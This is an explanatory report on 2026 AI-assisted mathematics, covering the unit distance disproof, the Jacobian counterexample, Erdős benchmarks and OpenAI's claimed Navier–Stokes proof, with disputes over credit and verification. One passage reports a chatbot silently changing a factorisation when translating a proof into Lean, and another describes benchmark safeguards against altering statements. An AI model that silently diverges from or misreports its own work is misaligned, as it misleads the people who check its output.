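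Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts to suggest an easier problem, which Barreto called "gaslighting". On 4 January Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, had formalized it in Lean. But the problem was vaguely worded on the website, and the forum decided the proof covered only part of what Erdős had meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to the version the forum had settled on. It did, and Aristotle produced a new formal proof on 6 January.

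Barreto said that nobody had supplied a mathematical observation between the two attempts, though people had thought for a while that somebody had. Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, vouched that AI had produced the result autonomously. A forum member with a good record of finding old solutions looked for one and found none. Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into a proof that people could read.

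This was a direct result. People clarified the question between the two attempts, but that is closer to setting the task than to steering the proof.

The solution to Problem 728 was not a breakthrough. Carl Pomerance, whose 2015 paper on a related question used similar methods, replied within a week that he could get much the same result by modifying his own argument, and then did so. Variants of the 728 proof solved Problems 729 and 401 a few days later, which suggests that all three had stayed open for lack of attention.

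The same pair later went further with Problem 1196, which asks how large a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21, in which no number divides another. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which formalised the proof, describes a method "suggested by output of GPT-5.4 Pro" that uses random processes moving between numbers and their divisors. Price says he lacks the mathematical knowledge to verify what the models give him, so he is unlikely to have supplied the key idea. He asks a chatbot for a solution, gives it to a fresh copy to criticise, and repeats this until the answer looks sound. Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and other professional mathematicians also co-wrote the resulting paper of May 2026. The idea seems to have come from the model, but the finished paper is a joint effort.

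### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. This became perhaps the best-known question in discrete geometry. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a way to use the grid that gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, for some constant *C*. As *n* grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that nobody could do much better, so any fixed exponent above 1 would eventually be too high. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times *n*^(4/3).

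On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0. The model's proof gave no value for δ. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then sharpened each step and showed that δ = 0.014 works. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2. But *C*/log log *n* keeps shrinking as *n* grows and δ does not, so the new arrangements eventually have more unit distances than the earlier ones, though only for enormous numbers of points.

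### How the construction works

Erdős started from the ordinary square grid. Each point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those twelve neighbours one unit away, which raises the number of unit distances among *n* points from about 2*n* to about 6*n*. Some other distances give even more, but a longer distance needs a larger grid, and the best compromise gives Erdős's formula.

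The new proof generalises this trick. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version, which goes roughly as follows.

1. **Turn steps into numbers.** One can write the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind with whole *a* and *b* are the Gaussian integers. Among them, 5 is not prime, since 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The two factors are mirror images and have the same length, so their quotient, (3 + 4*i*)/5, has length exactly 1. Adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. The aim is to find many such unit steps without using many points.
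2. **Use a larger number system.** A Gaussian integer has two whole-number coordinates. The proof uses systems with 2*f* coordinates, where *f* can be as large as one likes. Each number then has a position in *f* different copies of the plane. In the systems the proof uses, which number theorists call CM fields, a number of length 1 in one copy has length 1 in all of them.
3. **Count the unit steps.** Among the Gaussian integers, 5 splits into one mirror-image pair of factors. In the larger systems a suitable prime, such as 101, splits into *f* pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations, and allowing factors to repeat up to *k* times gives (*k* + 1)^*f*. The factors are "ideals", which do not always correspond to actual numbers. But ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and the quotient of two ideals from the same class does correspond to a number. If there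 are *h* classes, there are at least (*k* + 1)^*f*/*h* unit steps.
4. **Keep the penalties small.** As *f* grows, *h* can grow too, and the numbers can spread out so that fewer of them fit into a given region. Either effect could cancel the gain. A theory due to Golod and Shafarevich supplies an endless sequence of larger and larger systems, an infinite class field tower, in which neither penalty grows faster than *c*^*f* for some fixed *c*. A large enough *k* then outweighs both.
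5. **Flatten the result.** Take all the numbers whose positions lie within a fixed region in every copy of the plane, and keep only the first copy. This leaves at most *A*^*f* points, with about *B*^*f* unit distances between them, where *B* is larger than *A*. The exponent log *B*/log *A* is therefore greater than 1, and it stays the same as *f* grows.

In this version the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. The model's own proof was slightly more complicated because it used several primes, and Sawin later saw that one was enough.

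Erdős kept the number system fixed and enlarged the grid, while the new proof keeps the region fixed and enlarges the number system. Sawin points out that people would have had trouble getting from one to the other, because replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed system of this kind and enlarging the grid as Erdős did gives exactly Erdős's bound again. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using different number systems and thought of letting them grow, but he found that prospect "very scary".

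### Did the model do it alone?

OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing whether the model could contribute to research by running it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the writing using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

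OpenAI also released an abridged record of the model's reasoning, which includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." The number theorist Arul Shankar noticed that most of the record was about building a counterexample, although nearly all experts believed the conjecture was true. The model went quickly through many different ideas and became methodical once it reached the right one.

The announcement gives neither the prompt nor the number of other problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders must take the company's word that nobody steered the model. Later experiments make that claim more believable. Xiao Ma got the disproof from a public version of ChatGPT, though only after telling it that a disproof existed. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration.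 Its developers already knew that the approach worked, and the system's 22-page draft is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Still, since models could find the idea in these experiments, OpenAI's model probably didn't need secret human help.

The proof is in little doubt. OpenAI sent it to outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of class field towers and soon concluded that the argument was right. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes two earlier theorems. A second, independent formalisation relies on the same two theorems. These formal versions matter because OpenAI chose the experts who wrote the companion paper, and one of them, Tsimerman, announced in July that he was joining the company.

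There is also unusually good evidence that mathematicians considered the problem important before a model solved it. In April, Bloom, annoyed by people who thought all Erdős problems were trivial, published a list of the ten he considered most important, including the unit distance problem. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The combinatorialist Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about it.

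By the definitions used here, this is a direct breakthrough because the model came up with the idea and carried it out. People chose the problem, checked the proof, and explained it better than the model had.

### How hard was it really?

Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals, "without any hesitation". He had first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were about to become unnecessary. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea, while a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not claim that the model had found this one that way.

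Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, then to generalise Erdős's grid, and then to try number systems of increasing size. He thinks this list is fairly short, and guesses that the proof of the related distinct distances conjecture, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need a much longer one. The first hint, which Ma gave ChatGPT, is more important than it seems, because Gowers had thought about the problem himself and it had never occurred to him that the conjecture might be false.

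Bloom was a little less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and a little less again when he saw that it extended Erdős's own construction. To find it, he says, a human would have needed time to spend on the problem, willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number systems, and knowledge of class field theory, and few people had all four. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. It shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it provides no powerful new tools in geometry.

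Litt called the model's counterexample the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself". Melanie Matchett Wood, Litt's co-author on the paper, thinks the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to bring them together before the proof existed. Her point weakens the idea that the model reasoned in a way people cannot, but it does not make the result less important. She also complains that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work that a human author would have had to cite.

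Mathematicians quickly used the result. Sawin's value of 0.014 is within a factor of 24 of the largest δ that the 1984 limit allows, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) describes later work on improving it. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, another well-known Erdős problem. The conjecture is that, for any set of numbers, the collection of all sums of pairs or the collection of all products of pairs must be large. They found sets of real numbers for which both collections are smaller than conjectured. The version for whole numbers is still open.

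### The Jacobian counterexample

The unit distance proof takes a few pages of advanced number theory. The Jacobian counterexample fits in a social media post, and anyone comfortable with fractions can check its main part.

A polynomial rule can turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point is the factor by which it stretches small volumes there, with a minus sign if it also mirrors them. If the determinant is never zero, the rule does not crush space anywhere. The Jacobian conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule must undo the first. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* traces the two-variable version to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and the general one to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians published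 proofs that contained subtle errors. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to these three outputs:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see near the origin, where the terms with more than one factor become negligible and the rule is almost (z, y, 2x). That rule swaps two coordinates, which makes the determinant negative, and doubles one of them. Remarkably, the determinant is the same at every other point.

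Yet three different inputs give the same output. For the second and third inputs below, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2.

| Input | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

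This rule has no inverse, because the three inputs all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Adding variables that the rule leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension too. The two-variable case, where Kraus began, remains open.

The example is surprising because a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, while making the determinant constant can impose about 1,300 conditions. Trying random polynomials would have been hopeless. A geometric explanation has since emerged, and Tao gives a version that needs little algebraic geometry in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. It uses the rule that takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic one and multiplies them to give a cubic. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors, and any of the three could have been the original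 linear polynomial, so three inputs share one output. If the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to the cubic does not mix up their roots, so the rule is reversible locally. It is still surprising, even to Tao, that a suitable slice of this construction is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

### What Mathew, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 did

The only direct account of the discovery is Levent Alpöge's post, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, thanks Mathew for raising the question and "my other close friend fable" for putting in the work while the World Cup final was on. The post then gives the formula for the map. So Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 on a question Mathew had raised, and the model's work led to the map.

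The joke about the World Cup is weak evidence that the model worked unattended. Alpöge is an expert who could have given the model a promising form for the map or rejected a series of bad attempts. A Monash Lens article written shortly after the announcement noted that the prompts and the model's output were not public. Without them, it is not possible to tell whether the model produced the result alone or with expert help.

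Verification is much less of a problem. Besides the quick check in Lean, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the determinant and the three inputs in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

Experts disagree about how much the result matters. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said it was probably the biggest conjecture that AI had helped to settle so far. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed. He said Smale had wanted the problem solved because mathematicians would learn something from the solution, and that they learn little from a bare formula. The geometric explanation partly answers that objection, but it came only afterwards.

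### Astra's ten results and the Riemann hypothesis

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, this time from a model named Astra. Three of them solved problems posed by Erdős. METR also credits Astra with constructing a "non-sofic" group. A group is an abstract system of symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Nobody had found a non-sofic group before, and the question of whether one exists was on Ben Green's respected list of 100 open problems.

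These results make it harder to dismiss the unit distance disproof as a lucky exception. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) names two other famous Erdős problems that AI systems have solved, numbers 146 and 183, and calls the solutions of all three a watershed. Problem 146 is about Turán numbers, which measure how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern, and Problem 183 is about colouring the links of a network without making a single-colour triangle (*OpenFrontiers*, 2026). Bloom had previously criticised people for using his website to measure AI progress, so his praise carries some weight.

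Anthropic has also published a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to a passage that METR quotes, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. If that account is complete, it is stronger evidence than the Jacobian post that no expert steered the model. The account is Anthropic's own, however, and the hypothesis remains unproved.

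In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao objected more generally that companies announce successes but not failures. They often do not say what the attempts cost, how much people guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. This objection applies to Astra's August results, and even more strongly to OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations.

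### How often do models succeed?

Researchers can avoid selective reporting by choosing the problems in advance and counting the failures, but the results depend heavily on which problems they choose.

| Problems | System | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 492 conjectures about number sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| The same 492 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus | Similar | 9% |
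| 353 formalised Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | A few hundred dollars | 9 (2.5%) |
| 68 Erdős problems chosen for difficulty and interest | GPT-6 Astra | $300 or 72 hours | 2 (3%) |
| The same 68 | Four other models | $300 or 72 hours | 0 |

The first two rows come from *OEIS Open* (2026), whose conjectures are about entries in an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Many of these conjectures may never have received serious attention, so a 30% success rate is better evidence of how hard they are than of how well AI does research in general.

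DeepMind announced nine successes on Erdős problems in May. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. The agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that Aletheia's 13 out of 700 is also not a success rate for proofs, because it counts old solutions along with new ones. Experts who graded 200 of the project's candidate solutions found that only 6.5% correctly answered the intended question, a figure that better reflects the burden of checking. Bloom now complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages that a model has written and checked but no human has read.

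Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom designed the most demanding of these tests. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, all of which he judged would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if solved. The models worked without internet access or human help, but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To score, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. A separate program checked each proof in isolation to prevent cheating, such as altering the statement.

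A score of 3% probably understates what Astra can do. It had one attempt at each problem, and a model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks standard theorems that the argument needs. The problems were also the ones left over after companies and hobbyists had spent months on the list.

Astra's two successes may be clearer examples of direct results than anything in the announcements. An expert had judged the problems important beforehand, nobody guided the model, and a program verified the proofs. The proofs could still lack new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone has missed.

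### Why Erdős problems suit models

Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where models have done better than in other areas of mathematics. Many take only a sentence or two to state and need no elaborate theory to understand. They range from neglected curiosities to famous conjectures, so a system at almost any level can solve some of them. Before Bloom started his website in 2023, the problems were scattered across more than a thousand papers. Now a company can run a model on hundreds of them at once, and volunteers have already written many of the statements in Lean.

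Models are also better suited to long searches that will probably fail. A mathematician who spends a year looking for an unlikely counterexample may have nothing to show for it, whereas a company whose model fails to find one loses only some computing time. Gowers thinks this, together with their encyclopaedic knowledge, gives models a distinct advantage on problems whose solutions are surprising but not too complicated. He doubts that they will stay limited to such problems, and expects them to solve many soon that will be hard to explain away as easier than they looked.

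Litt points out that much of mathematics does not come as a list of problems. In his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, mathematicians tend to work on long research programmes, and famous questions rarely have short, clever answers. AI had affected the area very little when he wrote this in May, though he expected that to change. Two months later, the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, was resolved with an answer short enough to post on X.

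## What did people and AI each do in the claimed Navier–Stokes proof?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The agents seem to have supplied the new mathematics, but OpenAI's staff redirected them and passed ideas between groups during the work, so this is a team result by the definition used here. Mathematicians who have studied the proof take it seriously, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has not yet ruled on it.

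### The question about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, write them as

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure and *f* any outside force. The first two terms are the acceleration of the moving fluid. The term Δ*u* is the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. The condition ∇ · *u* = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed.

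Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody could show whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it forms a singularity, or "blowup", where the speed at some point in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. The question matters because it would be surprising if such simple laws allowed blowup. The answer has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and cannot blow up.

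The official problem, written by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles it. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D say that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. A proof of breakdown may therefore use an outside force, but the force must be smooth, because an infinite force would produce an infinite speed and make the problem trivial.

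OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite at one point while its total energy stays finite.

### A vortex that gets thinner and faster

The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis, "like spaghetti" in OpenAI's description. The width of its core, λ, shrinks roughly like the square root of the time remaining before the singularity. The core's length shrinks like λ^(1 − δ), where δ is a fixed number below 1/200, so the core becomes slightly more elongated as it collapses. Its speed grows like 1/λ^(1 + δ), so when the time remaining falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises a little more than tenfold.

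The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed. That product scales as λ^(1 − 3δ), which shrinks to zero, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

The hard part is making such a vortex obey the equations. Lei and Ren explain the construction in Part I and in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), and it goes roughly as follows.

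1. **Build a vortex that almost works.** In a ring-shaped region around the axis, the flow lacks some of the momentum transfer that the equations demand. An outside force could supply it, but that force would become infinite at the singularity.
2. **Add ripples.** The proof fills the ring with small, fast oscillations called pulses. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but the product of two components of that velocity need not, just as a cosine averages to zero while its square averages one half. The pulses can therefore carry momentum across the ring without any net flow of their own. Layers of the vortex sliding past each other amplify each pulse, and viscosity then damps it.
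3. **Get the direction right.** Making a pulse *a* times stronger multiplies the momentum it carries by *a*², which is never negative. Pulses can therefore carry momentum only in a limited range of directions, and the original vortex needs a shape for which the missing transfer always lies in that range.
4. **Clean up.** The pulses introduce smaller errors, and further rounds of correction reduce those. What remains at the end fades faster than any power of λ as the singularity approaches. This remainder is smooth, and it serves as the outside force.

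### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. The table follows the company's own account of what happened next.

| Stage | What people did | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Start, 1 September | Heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems; chose to try all the open ones and a few others; gave versions A and B, and versions C and D, to separate groups of agents | Started work, with tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet |
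| Easier problems | Added several, including blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity | Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem, with no outside force, in about 50 hours |
| Concentration | Judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem; moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems; gave them the Euler solution; later switched them to a further trained version of the model | Worked on Navier–Stokes in groups, one of which had about 10,000 agents |
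| Exchange of ideas | Encouraged the groups to try different approaches; used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote them into new prompts | Produced those ideas; the group that found the proof received such prompts |
| Proof, 5 September | None described | Finished about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| Formalisation | Gave the job to GPT-6 Astra | Wrote and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours |

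The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Most of these interventions are what a manager does, deciding who works on what, but the exchange of ideas affected the content of the proof. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the staff may have added no mathematics. But the "most useful" ideas had to be selected, and OpenAI does not explain how much of the selection Codex did and how much its staff did. This matters because many of OpenAI's researchers are good mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that the company first told his collaborator that it had used "very little human input", and that he learned only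 during a later call that a whole team had been working on the problem.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, were the source of the rumours. They had come close to solving a Millennium problem. Shortly before midnight on 7 September, they announced that smooth forces can cause blowup in three related systems: the Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations for fluids driven by buoyancy, and the equations for fluid seeping through porous material.

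Buckmaster and Alpöge took their strategy from Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowup by stacking infinitely many layers of motion, each harmless by itself. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to get from rough forces to smooth ones. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year until a breakthrough in mid-August. He called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They verified the proof in Lean on 22 August and were still trying to make it readable when the rumours led them to publish early.

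People and AI produced the claimed proof as a team. People supplied the strategy, AI models did much of the work to extend it, and two experts stayed involved throughout.

Buckmaster's complaint is partly about where OpenAI's idea came from. He says that hardly anyone else was trying smooth forces, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find that approach within days. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. Some reports, such as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), say the pair alleged that OpenAI accessed their data, but Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether it had and was accusing nobody.

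OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It acknowledges that they were first on Euler with a force and says it offered them a joint announcement. Buckmaster says he declined two proposals, including one for him to present the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reports that OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how the work began.

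The mathematics gives OpenAI some support and makes it unlikely that the model copied Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof. Smooth forces are part of the official problem, and the company says it assigned agents to all four versions, so the agents did not need a leak to consider them. The arguments also differ. In Lei and Ren's comparison, Alpöge and Buckmaster use each layer of motion to amplify a finer one, while OpenAI's proof uses pulses to make up for what a single collapsing vortex lacks. OpenAI's Euler result also needs no force. Only OpenAI could say whether Alpöge and Buckmaster's sessions made the model better at such problems.

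The rumour helped by convincing OpenAI that these problems were worth attempting. Both teams relied heavily on published human work. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### What the Lean proof settles

A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement in the file, so people still have to confirm that this statement matches the official problem. A small error in a definition can make a theorem far easier to prove. For example, if the file required the force to be smooth only *before* the singularity, one could take almost any collapsing flow and define the force as whatever makes that flow satisfy the equations.

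A Lean check also doesn't show that a paper written in ordinary language alongside the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to translate it into Lean, the chatbot used the right one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, so Lean accepted a correct proof that differed from the written one.

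They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. The difference in derivatives is probably harmless, since the functions involved are smooth and have derivatives of every order. But the mismatches mean that readers cannot rely on the Lean code to verify each step of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

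Checking the statement takes much less work than understanding the proof. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has firm mathematical foundations, which is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that five physicists compared the Lean version with the problem and said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

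### Where the checking stood in December

Lei and Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, have done the most thorough public work on the Navier–Stokes proof. Their two papers total more than 280 pages and present the whole argument in a form that other specialists can follow. Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claim no original mathematical contribution, but they simplified the correction cycle and introduced a new model to explain the innermost part of the vortex. That is hard to do without understanding the argument, so their papers are better evidence for the written proof than the Lean code is.

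Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) build on the result in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*. They splice a shrunken copy of OpenAI's singular flow into other smooth flows, and show that every smooth flow has another near it that blows up. The paper starts from OpenAI's solution, so it is not an independent check of that solution.

The Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December made no stronger claim and defended the "unhurried" pace of evaluation.

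Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) sets out the Clay Institute's rules for the prize. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a peer-reviewed journal of worldwide standing. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area. It may also honour people whose earlier work was crucial to the solution, which could favour Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI published its paper itself, so the two years have probably not begun. The company says it does not intend to claim the prize.

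A stronger result may overtake OpenAI's before then. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming blowup with no outside force, which would show that statement A is false. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement matched the problem.

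The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude's earlier attempt under Jarred Sumner had left open. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs. By Alpöge's account, this was also a team result. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand.

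### Direct or team?

People chose the Navier–Stokes problem, as they usually do. Lean checked the proof's logic, and outside mathematicians have done much of the explaining. None of this would disqualify the proof as a direct result.

After seeing the Euler solution, OpenAI's staff decided what it implied for the other problems, moved the agents accordingly, and had ideas from one group passed to another. The unit distance disproof, by contrast, came from a single run. By the definition used here, this steering makes the Navier–Stokes proof a team result, although the AI system seems to have had the decisive ideas and carried them out. Feng and colleagues might still give it their highest autonomy grade, because they ask only whether the human intervention was essential. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the successful group needed the other group's ideas. The company could settle much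 of this by publishing the prompts, or by rerunning the system with an agent in charge of passing ideas between groups.

OpenAI's Euler result may be a clearer case of AI working alone. The company describes no human guidance during those 50 hours, though its account is brief. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), the proof adds ever finer oscillations to a smooth flow. The changes to the starting velocity shrink fast enough to keep it smooth, but the velocity later becomes arbitrarily steep. If the proof holds up and nobody guided the agents, it is a breakthrough on a famous problem by AI alone.

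### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, a small fraction of what Navier–Stokes took.

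About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three preprints within a day of the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported. These early numbers are a poor guide to the true error rate because experts need months to read so much material. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

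Reviewers disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard considers the release more important than the Navier–Stokes proof.

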